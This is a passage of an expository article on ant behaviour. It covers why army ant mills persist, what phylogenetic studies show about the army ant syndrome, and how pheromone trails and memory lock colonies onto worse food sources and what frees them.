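Another possibility is that the sense of direction survives, but only as a rule to keep going the same way along the trail. On a trail with a nest at one end, that rule takes an ant to or from the nest, but on a loop it keeps her circling and makes the mill more durable. Turning a milling ant round on her own trail, with no other ants nearby, would test this. If she turned back, she would still have the sense of direction that ants show on a raid, whereas carrying on in the new direction would mean she had lost it. Couzin and Franks report no such test.

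### Do fish and caterpillars mill for the same reason?

The processionary caterpillars and schooling fish in Schneirla's comparison also end up following one another in a circle, but they respond to different things.

Processionary caterpillars travel in single file, each keeping close behind the one in front and laying silk as it goes. If the leader comes up behind the last caterpillar, the file closes into a loop. This is the simplest form of Porter's account of the looping leader. The caterpillars were all walking the same way before the loop closed, so they don't need head-on meetings to settle on a direction. Silk also lasts longer than the volatile pheromone of army ants, so the loop depends less on constant renewal.

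Fish leave no trail, but they can form a mill just by responding to their neighbours' current positions and movements. A school that scatters has to form its mill again from nothing, while scattered ants can find the old circle still marked on the ground. Ryan notes that his equations resemble an earlier model by D'Orsogna and colleagues, in which self-propelled particles circle purely through attraction and repulsion.

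## Why has evolution not removed ant mills?

Natural selection tends to remove behaviour that kills animals and gains them nothing, so it is puzzling that army ants still form mills. The biologist Frédéric Delsuc offered an explanation in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* (2003). He drew on a family tree of army ants that Seán Brady had published the same year in *Evolution of the army ant syndrome*. The "syndrome" is a set of traits that army ants share: they forage only in groups, move nest often and have wingless queens. Delsuc's argument runs roughly as follows:

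1. Army ants cannot forage alone.
2. Their way of life arose once, in an ancestor common to all of them.
3. It has barely changed in about 100 million years.
4. Mills are therefore the price of a strategy that army ants cannot abandon.

The claim about foraging is well supported. Borowiec (2019), in *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*, writes that army ants never forage individually and that no known species lacks any part of the syndrome. The traits also seem to depend on one another. A wingless queen cannot fly away to found a colony by herself, so colonies multiply by splitting. A queen that lays enormous numbers of eggs also needs workers who can bring in enough prey to feed the brood. A lineage whose workers began to hunt singly would probably have to change its queens and its colony size too.

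### Did the army ant way of life evolve only once?

Brady's 2003 tree put all army ants on one branch, which implies that they inherited the syndrome from a single ancestor. *The rise of army ants and their relatives* (Brady, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 11 genes from 73 kinds of army ants and their closest relatives, which together form the subfamily Dorylinae. The result was much less clear. One statistical method strongly supported the single branch, but another gave it a score of only 53 or 71 out of 100, depending on the model.

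Support for a single origin almost vanished when the analysis excluded the DNA positions that change fastest. These positions can mislead because two lineages that have both changed a lot will share some DNA letters by chance. But no alternative tree did better, so the study weakened the case for a single origin but did not refute it.

Borowiec used far more data, with 2,166 stretches of DNA from 155 species covering all 27 genera in the subfamily. At first, different methods gave different trees. One still put all the army ants together, and some put the Old World genus *Aenictus* next to the New World army ants. *Aenictus* has changed so much since it split from its relatives that chance resemblance could explain the second result. When Borowiec removed it and repeated the analysis, the New World army ants moved to a different part of the tree, among New World ants that are not army ants.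 Removing one genus should not have moved them if their earlier position had been right.

The slowest-changing DNA, which is less prone to this error, and the protein sequences also placed the New World army ants among their non-army neighbours. Borowiec concluded that the syndrome evolved separately in the Old World and the New. On this tree, a single origin would require several lineages to have lost the syndrome, and no such loss is known. Recent work, including *Independent evolution of a living bridge* (Mizumoto, Arimoto and colleagues, 2026), treats the two origins as established.

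The figure of 100 million years has also come down. Borowiec estimates that the whole subfamily is 74 million years old, with a margin of error from 53 to 101 million. The living New World army ants share an ancestor from about 28 million years ago, and the main Old World lineages split about 58 million years ago. That is still a very long time to keep the same set of traits, so Delsuc's point about persistence still holds, but less strongly.

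Army ants have kept that set of traits but changed where they hunt. *A molecular phylogeny of Dorylus army ants* (Kronauer, Schöning and colleagues, 2007) found that *Dorylus*, an Old World genus, first foraged underground and later moved up into the leaf litter. From there, one line began hunting on the surface and another went back underground.

Evidence about the African genus *Aenictogiton* could still change this history. The genus is the closest relative of *Dorylus*, and biologists assume that it is an army ant, but Borowiec found no direct evidence of how its workers behave. If they forage alone, then either *Aenictogiton* lost the army ant syndrome, which would be the first sign that a lineage can lose it, or the Old World army ants evolved the syndrome more than once.

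The trap explanation is also less convincing because the syndrome arose twice. If it had arisen only once, it might have been an accident that later species inherited and could not lose. A second origin suggests that the syndrome is beneficial, at least for ants of this kind.

### Did army ants need new rules to raid in masses?

Army ants may have needed little new behaviour to evolve mass raiding. In *Colony expansions underlie the evolution of army ant mass raiding*, Chandra, Gal and Kronauer (2020) studied the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, a relative of army ants that lives in much smaller colonies. It hunts in group raids, in which a scout finds prey, runs home and rouses her nestmates, who stream out to the food.

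They filmed 31 such raids in colonies of 25 individually marked ants. In 30 of them, the scout did not lead the column. Her nestmates found the prey by closely retracing her path home, which suggests she had marked the path with pheromone. So this relative of army ants relies on trail following even though its colonies are small, and army ants probably inherited the habit.

Chandra and colleagues then tested colonies of 10, 20, 50 and 100 workers. The larger the colony, the more closely the ants coordinated their departures from the nest. In colonies of 50 or more, a column sometimes set off even though no scout had found anything. According to Harvard University's *How army ants' iconic mass raids evolved*, the first ants in such a column step out hesitantly and turn back, others push them out again or take their place, and each ant extends the trail a little.

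Finally, the researchers set up two colonies of about 5,000 workers, roughly ten times larger than any in nature. Thousands of ants joined these raids, the trails branched, and the ants attacked several food sources at once. Of 47 initial recruitment events, 43 took place outside the nest, usually at the front of the raid. Army ants recruit in the same way. A few scouts just ahead of the front find prey and lay trails back to the raid.

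If mass raids result from large colony size and not from special rules, then smaller colonies might return to scout-led raids without any change in how each ant behaves. If army ants are trapped in mass raiding, the cause would then be whatever keeps their colonies large. The evidence is limited because only two colonies reached 5,000 workers, and army ants may have evolved further rules over tens of millions of years.

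### Could the raids continue without the mills?

Even if army ants can never give up group foraging, they might still evolve a rule that breaks up mills. For example, an ant could stop marking the ground after walking too long without reaching a nest or prey, as the simulated ants of Malíčková and colleagues do after 80 seconds.

A limit of eighty seconds would be far too short for an army ant. A raiding column can be over 100 metres long, according to *Directional raids by army ants as an adaption to patchily distributed food*. An ant running at 13 centimetres a second takes about 13 minutes to cover that distance, and one carrying a load at the speeds Beebe measured takes about half an hour. A one-hour limit would allow either trip, but the ants in Beebe's circle would still have stopped renewing their trail on the first morning.

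Perhaps no ant has ever been born with such a timer. That would also be a constraint, but it differs from Delsuc's because it concerns a missing safeguard, not group foraging itself. Alternatively, safeguards may have appeared occasionally but brought too little benefit to spread.

### Are mills too rare and too small to matter?

An alternative to Delsuc's evolutionary trap is that mills may be so rare, and may usually catch so small a part of the colony, that selection against them is weak. Strict trail following, however, benefits the colony on every raid. An *Eciton burchellii* raid can involve 200,000 ants, most of them running over ground that others have already covered. These ants add almost nothing to the search, but they follow the trail to the prey in large numbers and then follow it home.

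A simple calculation shows how lopsided the trade-off could be. Suppose that a looser rule would prevent every mill, but that a few more ants would stray and die on ordinary raids. Let *R* be the number of ants on a raid, *p* the chance that the raid produces a mill, *m* the number of ants the mill kills, and *b* the extra share of raiders lost under the looser rule. Counting only dead workers, strict following is the better rule whenever

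*bR* > *pm*, or equivalently *b* > *pm*/*R*.

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume raids of 200,000 ants, and nobody has measured the chance of a mill.

| Assumed mill | Chance per raid | Ants killed | Average loss per raid | Strict following wins if the looser rule loses more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and rare | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 ants | 1 extra ant in 222,000 |
| Small and common | 1 in 15 | 900 | 60 ants | 1 extra ant in 3,300 |
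| Whole colony | 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 4 ants | 1 extra ant in 50,000 |

One mill in 15 raids is about the highest rate that fits Rettenmeyer's 45 raids without a mill. Even at that rate, strict following is still the better rule if a looser one would lose just one more ant in every 3,000.

The last row shows why averages from small mills can mislead. If a mill killed an entire colony only once in 100,000 raids, or about once in 270 years for a colony that raids daily, the average loss would still be more than four times that from the small, rare mills. It would also be a worse loss, because the queen would die too and the colony would leave no more offspring. The rival explanation therefore holds only if mills almost never trap an entire healthy colony.

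Selection might fail to remove small mills even if a safeguard had no drawbacks. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when a difference in reproductive success is much smaller than 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective number of breeding animals in the population. If *N* is 1,000, this threshold is 0.05%. The small, rare mills in the table would kill about 330 workers a year, or 0.08% of a colony of 400,000. Because a colony is always raising new workers, these deaths would probably reduce its reproduction by less than 0.08%, and a safeguard against mills could easily disappear by chance.

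The harm a mill does also depends on colony size. Chandra and colleagues estimate that army ant colonies range from 10,000 to 10 million workers, depending on the species. If a mill killed 900 ants, the deaths would be 9% of the workers in a colony of 10,000 but only 0.009% in a colony of 10 million.

### What evidence would decide between the explanations?

The most useful figure would be the share of a colony's workers that die in mills each year. To measure it, researchers would have to follow many raids and nest moves from start to finish and count the dead. If mills killed several per cent of the workers, weak selection could hardly explain why mills persist, and some kind of constraint would seem much more likely. If they killed only a few hundred ants in a colony of several hundred thousand, there would be little need to look beyond weak selection.

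It would also help to know whether colonies differ in how strictly their workers follow trails, whether those differences are inherited, and whether the strictest colonies bring home more prey. Without inherited differences, selection cannot change how strictly workers follow trails. If strict colonies form more mills but also gather more food, then the trade-off in the calculation exists in real colonies.

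Comparing species would also test whether selection acts against mills wherever they are costly. If it does, army ant species with small colonies should escape from a circle sooner than species with large colonies when researchers confine equal numbers of each. The same test on clonal raider ants from colonies of 25 and 5,000 would show whether living in a large colony is enough to make ants more prone to milling.

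The Old World army ants matter most here because they offer a second, separate case of army ant evolution. All three early mills involved New World species. Mizumoto and colleagues point out that biologists know little about the behaviour of the Old World genus *Aenictus*. Their evidence that these ants can link their bodies into a bridge comes from one night in Borneo, when they cut a twig under a moving column and filmed for less than seven minutes. If Old World species mill just as readily under the same conditions, that would tie mills to the army ant way of life rather than to a peculiarity of the New World lineage.

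For now, weak selection is a better explanation of why ant mills persist than Delsuc's argument, which does more to explain why no known army ant has gone back to foraging alone.

### Can a circular mill be useful?

Some animals may benefit from milling. *Symsagittifera roscoffensis* is a small marine worm that feeds on nutrients produced with the help of algae living in its body. The algae need light. At low tide in spring and summer, the worms come up into shallow pools on the sand and form dense films in the sun. In Petri dishes, crowded worms swim together in a circle.

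Plant-animal worms also form circular mills in nature, which some scientists had doubted. Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018) describe four mills they saw on a beach in Guernsey over five days in June 2017, two of them by chance outside their planned survey, in *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*. The mills they filmed were 20 to 30 millimetres across and smaller than the pools, so the pools' edges had not forced the worms into a circle. One was a pair of mills side by side, turning in opposite directions.

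Sendova-Franks and colleagues suggest that a mill gathers the worms into a film. Newcomers join on the outside, the worms already circling move inwards to avoid them, and the centre becomes so crowded that it stops. Consistent with this, the smallest of the three recorded mills had an empty centre and the two larger ones were full. But this is a small sample, and the researchers didn't follow any mill until it became a film, nor did they show that milling brought the algae more light.

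They regard milling as adaptive in fish, because fish have to keep moving anyway, and as probably maladaptive in army ants. An army ant in a mill gets no closer to food or a nest, whereas a worm stuck in the middle of the crowd is, if they are right about the worms, already in the sunlit shallow water it needs.

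## Why do ant colonies stay on a worse trail?

Ants can keep using a path or food source after a better one becomes available. This lock-in does far less harm than an ant mill, in which ants walk in circles. Biologists can reliably produce lock-in in the laboratory, and they understand it much better than ant mills.

### A late short cut and a late rich feeder

When Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) have both a long and a short path to food from the start, the colony usually settles on the short one. No ant has to compare the two, because ants that happen to take the short path get back sooner, so that path collects pheromone sooner and later ants follow the stronger trail.

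Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, also ran this test with the short path added only after the ants had established a trail on the long one. In most trials, the majority of ants kept using the long path. An ant on the short path still got back sooner, but by then hardly any ants were taking it.

The same thing can happen with food. In *Le recrutement de masse*, a paper from a 1987 conference, Beckers, Deneubourg and Pasteels asked whether ants' trail communication might be "too efficient". They connected each colony's nest to a foraging area, usually 80 centimetres square. When they put out weak and strong sugar solutions at the same time, black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) preferred the strong one. They then offered only the weak solution, waited until the number of ants feeding there had levelled off, and added a solution ten times as concentrated.

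The colony did not switch to the strong solution, even though some ants found it, drank and laid a trail home. Neither discovery nor recruitment had failed outright, but the new trail was too faint to compete with the old one, which recruits followed as they left the nest.

*Argentine ants (Linepithema humile) use adaptable transportation networks to track changes*, by Latty, Holmes and colleagues, summarises a fuller study that Beckers and others published in 1990. Three trail-laying species (*L. niger*, the Argentine ant and *Pheidole pallidula*) all concentrated on the richer food if they found it first or at the same time as the poorer food. If they found the poorer food first, they mostly stayed with it.

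### How does an ant choose between two trails?

Models of these experiments usually describe an ant at a fork with one formula. If the two branches are A and B, the probability that she takes A is

*P*(A) = (*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ].

- *A* and *B* are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, counted here in marks.
- *k* is the attraction of a branch with no pheromone on it. The larger *k* is, the more marks it takes before the trail makes much difference.
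- *n* is how sharply the ants respond to a difference between the branches.

*The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) cites fitted values of *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 for the Argentine ant, and *k* = 6 and *n* = 2 for *L. niger*.

Suppose branch A has 100 marks and branch B has none. With the Argentine ant's values, the chance of taking A is 120² / (120² + 20²), or about 97%. If *n* were 1 instead of 2, it would be 120 / (120 + 20), or about 86%. Both rules heavily favour the marked branch, but the difference between them determines whether the colony can ever leave it.

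### Why does a lead last?

Ants help to mark the branch they choose, so a branch keeps its lead only if its share of the ants is at least as large as its share of the pheromone. Suppose branch A has 60 marks and branch B has 40. With *k* = 20 and *n* = 1, A attracts 80 / (80 + 60), or 57% of the ants, which is less than its 60% of the marks. Its lead therefore shrinks as new marks replace those that evaporate. With *n* = 2, A attracts 64% of the ants and its lead grows.

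The table below shows the 100-to-0 case over several rounds, assuming that traffic keeps the total at 100 marks and that fresh marks completely replace the old ones each round.

| Rounds of renewal | Share of marks on A if *n* = 1 | Share of marks on A if *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 86% | 97% |
| 2 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 | 68% | 96% |
| Eventually | 50% | 96% |

With *n* = 1, an even split is the only balance, whatever the starting point. With *n* = 2, there can be others. Setting A's share of the ants equal to its share of the marks gives a second condition for balance, *AB* = *k*². If the total is 100 marks and *k* is 20, this balance has about 96 marks on one branch and 4 on the other. Either branch can end up with the 96, depending on which got ahead.

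Even with an exponent above 1, the condition *AB* = *k*² has an uneven solution only if the total number of marks is more than 2*k*, which is 40 for the Argentine ant's values. Below that, even a large lead fades. At 50 marks, the split is 80% to 20%.

Simulations by Lanan and colleagues show the same dependence on *k*. They let colonies of 5 to 2,000 ants forage at four identical feeders and scored the result from 0 (ants evenly spread) to 1 (all at one feeder). With *k* = 0, the score was 0.034 for *n* = 1, 0.604 for *n* = 2 and 0.844 for *n* = 3. With the Argentine ant's values, *n* = 2 and *k* = 20, it was only 0.026. The simulated trails were usually too faint to affect the ants' choices much when *k* was this large, although the bias toward one feeder increased with the number of ants.

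### Can better food overcome the lead?

Lock-in is a failure when the second option is better, which cannot happen with identical branches. *Modulation of trail laying in the ant Lasius niger* reports that *L. niger* foragers feeding on strong sugar solution lay 43% more marks than those feeding on weak solution. The concentrations included the two that Beckers and colleagues used in 1987, so adding that difference to the formula gives a rough version of their experiment.

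Suppose traffic maintains 100 marks on the poor feeder's trail when every ant uses it, and the rich feeder then appears with an unmarked path. With *k* = 6 and *n* = 2, the colony settles with about 99.6% of its ants still going to the poor feeder. With *n* = 1 and everything else the same, 88% end up at the rich one. The extra marking is the same in both cases, but with *n* = 2 too few ants reach the rich feeder for that marking to shift the traffic.

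This calculation overstates how trapped the colony is, since real ants kept feeding at the rich source in small but steady numbers. Some will find it by wandering around the foraging area, without reaching the fork.

The fitted values are also somewhat suspect. In *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory*, von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) point out that modellers originally chose the numbers for Argentine ants to make the model match the shortest-path experiments. Those experiments therefore can't be used as evidence for the numbers. Researchers later measured how the ants respond to different concentrations of pheromone. Von Thienen and colleagues put the measured responses into simulations and found that a psychometric function, a type of curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the response, explained the experiments satisfactorily.

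For *L. niger* the formula has better support, because it closely fitted data on the ants' own choices at a fork. The general conclusion that a steep enough response preserves an early lead is much more reliable than any particular value of *k* or *n*.

### How much do evaporation and a head start matter?

Evaporation doesn't end lock-in because the ants keep renewing the old trail. Models predict that a colony can stay on it for much longer than a single mark lasts. Evaporation also affects both trails, so it doesn't favor the newer one.

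How long the pheromone lasts limits how strong a trail can get. The number of marks on a steadily used trail is roughly the number laid per minute multiplied by the average lifetime of a mark in minutes. *Modulation of trail laying* puts that lifetime at 47 minutes in *L. niger*, so ants laying a total of one mark a minute would maintain a trail of about 47 marks. In the calculation above, with *n* = 2 and 43% more marking for the rich feeder, a colony stays trapped only if the old trail can hold about 25 marks or more. A trail of 47 marks is well above that level. If the pheromone lasted half as long, the trail would hold only 23 or 24 marks, and the colony would move to the rich feeder.

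Heavy traffic can maintain a trail even when the pheromone evaporates quickly. If each mark lasts five minutes and the ants lay ten a minute, the trail still holds 50 marks. A volatile pheromone therefore doesn't protect a large colony from lock-in.

Pheromone trails last from minutes in *Aphaenogaster albisetosus* to days in *Atta cephalotes*, a leafcutter ant that harvests permanent food sources. Trail lifetimes also vary within a species. Jeanson and colleagues note that temperature and the surface under the trail strongly affect how long pheromone persists. The same colony, following the same rules, might therefore get stuck on a worse trail on one surface but not on another.

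With a mark lifetime of 47 minutes and one mark a minute, the first trail needs a lead of only about five marks, or about five minutes of traffic, when the rich feeder appears. With so few marks, chance would often decide the result in a real colony. Still, the calculation suggests that by waiting for feeding to level off, Beckers and colleagues gave the poor feeder a far bigger lead than it needed.

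A head start also has to be large relative to the difference in quality to keep a colony on the worse trail. de Biseau, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1991), in *Du recrutement alimentaire aux decisions collectives*, tested *Myrmica sabuleti*, an ant that recruits by trail to large sugar sources. Colonies feeding on a 0.1-molar sugar solution switched to a 1-molar one when it appeared, but colonies feeding on a 0.5-molar solution stayed with it.

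Colonies switch to a better food source much more easily when it isn't new to them. Latty and colleagues gave 29 groups of about 1,000 Argentine ants three feeders, one of them twice as concentrated as the other two, and changed which feeder was the strong one every hour. The ants tracked the changes, with the strong feeder attracting more than its one-third share. Argentine ants are one of the species that Goss and Beckers had found could get stuck on a worse trail. They probably did better here because they were already visiting all three feeders, so traffic to an improved feeder did not have to build up from nothing.

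### Which species get stuck?

The 1987 experiments compared five species. *L. niger* and the Argentine ant, which recruited only by trail, stayed at the poor feeder. *Tetramorium caespitum* and *M. sabuleti*, in which a successful scout can lead a small group of nestmates to the food, moved to the rich one. The first groups set out about ten minutes after *T. caespitum* scouts found the rich feeder. A trail then built up behind them and took over the recruitment.

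The comparison between *L. niger* and *T. caespitum* is particularly useful because the two are otherwise similar. They often share the same habitat, and their colonies both average about 5,000 workers. A scout's memory of where she fed gets the first recruits past the old trail, which a faint new trail cannot do. Even so, the later result with *M. sabuleti* shows that the same species may or may not switch, depending on what the ants are leaving and what they are being offered.

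Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) also favour an early discovery. In experiments that David Sumpter and Madeleine Beekman published in 2003, colonies offered two equally strong feeders preferred whichever one they had found first. But their preferences can be weak. I'Anson Price and colleagues, who found that only a minority of colonies chose clearly between identical feeders, also gave 20 colonies a choice between unequal ones:

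| Feeders offered together | Favoured the stronger | Favoured the weaker | No clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 molar and 0.1 molar | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 molar and 0.1 molar | 6 | 0 | 14 |

A colony that never concentrates on one feeder has less to undo when a better one appears. These trials did not test whether Pharaoh's ants would switch to a better feeder added later, because both feeders were present from the start. Only one colony favoured a solution a tenth as strong as the alternative, but it shows that a colony can favour the poorer option even when the experimenters give it no head start.

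Honeybees are much less prone to this kind of lock-in. Lanan and colleagues explain that a bee in the hive does not compare dances for different patches before choosing one to follow. If three-quarters of the dancing is for one patch, about three-quarters of the recruits go there. This is the formula with *n* = 1 and *k* = 0. As long as some bees are already dancing for the patch that gets more dancing per visit, its share of recruits grows steadily, however many bees the other patch had at first.

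Small ant colonies can be flexible too. Shaffer (2014) found that colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a tiny ant that lives in small groups in cavities, moved their foragers when the better of two sugar feeders changed places.

### Can memory trap a colony without pheromone?

Most foragers have been to the fork before, which the explanations so far leave out. An ant that remembers finding food on the left may go left again whatever the trail is like, so a colony of such ants could stay at a poor feeder because of memory, not pheromone.

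In 2016 Tomer Czaczkes and colleagues separated the two explanations in experiments with *L. niger*. They found that the ants' individual memories were enough to keep a colony at the poorer of two feeders, so lock-in does not require a trail. Memory did not have this effect in their version of the test with a long and a short path, probably because the ants had not learned the route in enough detail.

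The results of the two classic experiments may therefore have different causes. Pheromone is still the best explanation for why the Argentine ants kept to the long path. Memory may have played a large part in keeping the *L. niger* colonies at the poor feeder, even though a pheromone model reproduces that outcome. Lanan and colleagues left memory out of their simulations because it could affect foraging in so many ways.

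An earlier sign of this came from the fifth species in the 1987 study, *Leptothorax unifasciatus*, which recruits by tandem running, in which one ant leads another to the food. Tandem pairs soon reached the rich feeder, but the colony ended up using both feeders about equally. Beckers and colleagues attributed this to the foragers' loyalty to the feeder they already knew.

Lock-in through pheromone should persist even if every experienced forager dies, because a strong trail also attracts new foragers. Lock-in through memory should fade, because it affects only the ants that have learned the route. If 100 foragers have learned the poor feeder and 20 new ones all go to the rich one, 83% of the workforce is still at the poor feeder, but that share falls as inexperienced ants replace the old foragers. Researchers could test which mechanism keeps a colony at the poor feeder by replacing the foragers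 and leaving the trail in place, or by replacing the marked surface and keeping the foragers.

Honeybees also have long memories. Latty and colleagues cite evidence that bees revisit a feeder for up to nine days after the food has moved. The colony can still redirect its effort because new recruits follow current dances rather than an old forager's habits.

### Is staying put always a mistake?

Beckers and colleagues tested how *L. niger* colonies responded when their food suddenly became much better. How often a colony meets such an improvement depends on what it eats, and the researchers did not conclude that the species forages badly. If food appears unpredictably and competitors take it quickly, a colony benefits from being able to redirect its ants at any time.

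Many ants instead feed on honeydew from aphid colonies, which are large, few and fairly stable. An ant colony that finds one benefits from committing many workers to it, but the strong trail that brings them there also makes the colony slow to leave. Some species rebuild the same permanent trail network every year.

Beckers and colleagues suggest that the few ants that kept visiting the rich feeder acted as a memory for the colony. When the first source runs out, such ants already know where the better one is and can start recruiting to it at once.

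## How do colonies leave a bad trail?

In the classic lock-in experiments, the poor feeder never ran out and ants had unrestricted access to it. Natural food sources are seldom so abundant and accessible. *L. niger* lives largely on honeydew, and each aphid colony produces a limited amount. Field studies cited by Grüter and colleagues found that each ant gets less when more workers crowd a natural food source, and that ants spread themselves among aphid colonies according to how much honeydew each one yields. Lock-in could therefore be partly a result of using unlimited feeders in the laboratory.

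### What happens when the first feeder is crowded?

Grüter and colleagues tested this with the six colonies they had used in their trials with identical feeders. Each colony had 2,400 to 4,700 workers. The ants found a feeder at one end of a T-shaped track. Fifteen minutes after the first ant began to drink, the researchers added a second feeder at the other end, about 30 centimetres away, with three times as many feeding holes. Up to eight ants could drink at each hole. Both feeders held unlimited syrup of the same strength, so the second was better only because more ants could drink from it at once.

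| Holes in first and second feeder | Room at the first feeder | What the colonies did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 8 ants | Moved most foragers to the second, within 10 minutes on average |
| 3 and 9 | 24 ants | Intermediate |
| 9 and 27 | 72 ants | Kept most foragers at the first |

The trail evaporates too slowly to explain a switch in ten minutes, since it lasts at least 40 minutes. The ants also kept marking the ground in crowded conditions. But the hungry ants changed where they went. In the trials with identical single-hole feeders, ants that had failed to get a drink were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk on to the other feeder.

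A simulation with 500 foragers reproduced all three results. A simulated ant that found the feeder full wandered off at random and ignored the trail. When the first feeder had room for eight ants and the second had room for 24, most of the feeding ants were at the second within four minutes of its opening. The trail to the second feeder became the stronger one only about four minutes later, so the new trail resulted from the switch rather than causing it. Colonies switched even when the pheromone on the old branch never decayed, although they switched sooner when it decayed faster.

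Crowding makes a colony switch feeders only if it is severe. In the simulation, a colony needed at least 150 foragers to leave a feeder with room for eight, and more than about 2,000 to leave one with room for 72, or roughly 20 to 30 foragers per place. The new food also has to be close. A colony of 500 foragers no longer switched when the feeders were about two metres apart, because too few wandering ants found the second one.

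So crowding can free a colony from a feeder that is too small, but not from a large feeder of weak syrup, where every ant drinks her fill and goes home to recruit more ants. This kind of lock-in is probably rarer outdoors than in the laboratory, but these results don't rule it out.

### Can mistakes free a colony?

Ants that stray from a trail sometimes find better food. Jeanson and colleagues note that there could therefore be an optimal error rate, high enough for a colony to discover alternatives and low enough for it to exploit them.

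The best-known evidence comes from *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments* (Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues, 2009), which tested colonies of the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, under changing conditions. The colonies could choose the better of two food sources, which many other trail-recruiting species fail to do. Meyer, Beekman and Dussutour report in *Noise-Induced Adaptive Decision-Making in Ant-Foraging* that existing models could not predict this flexibility, so they added continuous random fluctuations to the equations. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, a study of slime moulds, points out that the benefit of noise comes from general mathematical properties of self-organized systems, so it should not depend on the details of how ants forage.

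A calculation based on the previous section's *L. niger* example shows why error could help. The poor feeder's trail has 100 marks, and ants that visit the rich feeder mark 43% more. Suppose a fixed share of the ants ignore the pheromone and pick a branch at random.

| Ants choosing at random | Share at the rich feeder if the colony starts at the poor one | Share at the rich feeder if it starts at the rich one |
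|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 8% | 94% |
| 20% | 89% | 89% |

At 10%, the colony is still trapped. Above about 17%, it escapes, because the ants that reach the rich feeder by mistake mark its trail heavily enough to attract the rest. The same mistakes continue after the switch, so at 20%, about one ant in nine keeps going to the poor feeder for as long as both are open.

This calculation covers only the average effect of error. In a real colony, chance fluctuations might push the traffic over the threshold at a somewhat lower error rate, but a colony with a stronger trail would need more error to escape it.

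### How do ants mark a trail as useless?

In 2005 Elva Robinson and her colleagues reported that Pharaoh's ant foragers put a repellent pheromone on trail branches that lead to no food. The marks are strongest just after a fork. Other ants detect them from up to three centimetres away, and may zigzag, turn back or take the other branch. Many biologists had doubted that such a signal existed. Nigel Franks recalls in Science News' *Unway Sign* that reviewers were "scathing" about a 1990s model in which he and his colleagues had proposed one.

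*Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones in an ant foraging trail* (Robinson, Green and colleagues, 2008) reports how long the marks work. To test the repellent, the researchers cut a small piece of paper from an unrewarding branch in one colony and laid it at a fork in another. The repellent's effect lasted 78 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the short-lived attractive pheromone that leads ants to food. The repellent was also stronger at first. Where ants would otherwise have split evenly, a fresh repellent mark sent nearly all of them the other way, while a fresh attractive trail drew about 75%.

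That last figure is probably too high. The researchers calculated it from the 11 of 24 trials in which the ants clearly avoided the paper at the start. They left out the others because the marks are so localised that the cut piece could have missed them, but selecting trials by their result makes an effect look larger than it is.

Robinson, Ratnieks and Holcombe (2008), in *An agent-based model to investigate the roles of attractive and repellent pheromones*, tested what the repellent does for a colony by simulating a forked trail with food on one side. After ten minutes they moved the food to the other side and ran the simulation for ten more. With both pheromones, about 88% of the ants came home fed, as many as when the food was not moved. Without the attractive pheromone, the colony switched more slowly and 85% came home fed. Without the repellent, the colony never switched, so nearly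 every ant in the second half walked to an empty branch and only 48.5% of the ants came home fed.

The simulated ants were unusually easy to trap because, apart from a small error rate, they always took the more attractive branch. Even hungry ants added pheromone to any attractive trail they detected, so the colony could maintain a trail that led to no food. In a species where only successful foragers lay pheromone, such as *L. niger*, a trail to an empty feeder would eventually fade.

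In the model, ants lay the repellent only at a dead end without food. The repellent therefore helps a colony leave a source that has run out, but not one that still supplies weak syrup, so the classic form of lock-in would remain.

### Does it help to know the ground already?

Argentine ants lay pheromone as they explore, before they find any food. In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) tested whether this makes the ants more flexible. They built a one-metre maze whose paths represented the possible moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Ants could take 32,768 routes from nest to food without turning back, and the two shortest ran along the outer edges. The researchers tested sixty colonies of 500 or 1,000 workers, and gave half of them at least two hours in the empty maze first.

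After an hour of foraging, 93% of colonies with a trail were using a shortest route, except among small colonies that had not explored beforehand, where 43% were. The researchers then blocked the bridge on the busiest short route. An hour later, 90 to 93% of the colonies that had explored beforehand were using the remaining shortest route, compared with 73 to 79% of those that had not.

Prior exploration clearly made the trails more direct, with fewer detours before and after the blockage. Whether it helped colonies find the new shortest route is less certain, because the number of shortest routes in use by the end of the second hour did not differ significantly between the two groups.

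Ants also like to follow edges, which could have led them to the shortest routes by accident. Reid and colleagues therefore gave 24 more colonies a harder change, closing both outer bridges and opening one in the middle. By the end, many colonies had eaten enough to stop foraging. Fourteen still had a trail, and 13 of them were using a shortest route through the centre, including all seven that had explored beforehand and six of the seven that had not.

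This result is consistent with the earlier experiment in which Argentine ants ignored a late short cut. In that experiment, the old path still led to food, and every ant that took it came home fed and strengthened the trail. In the maze, the old path ended at a wall, so the ants had to search. They searched locally, working their way across the maze towards the open bridge, and then straightened the route.

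Exploration pheromone may help because it outlasts the marks that lead to food. Reid and colleagues cite a model of the big-headed ant in which the food trail fades soon after the food is gone, while exploration marks last longer and keep the rest of the ground familiar. They also found that single Argentine ants walked about a quarter faster in a maze that nestmates had marked than in a clean one.

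A network of food trails can do a similar job. Every hour, Latty and colleagues changed which of three feeders held the strongest syrup, and the colonies kept up mostly by using trails they already had. The average number of trails fell from 4.2 in the first hour to 2.4 in the second and 1.8 in the third. In 25 of the 29 groups, the final network was what remained of the first one. The other four groups built new trails, all to the feeder that had the strongest syrup at the time.

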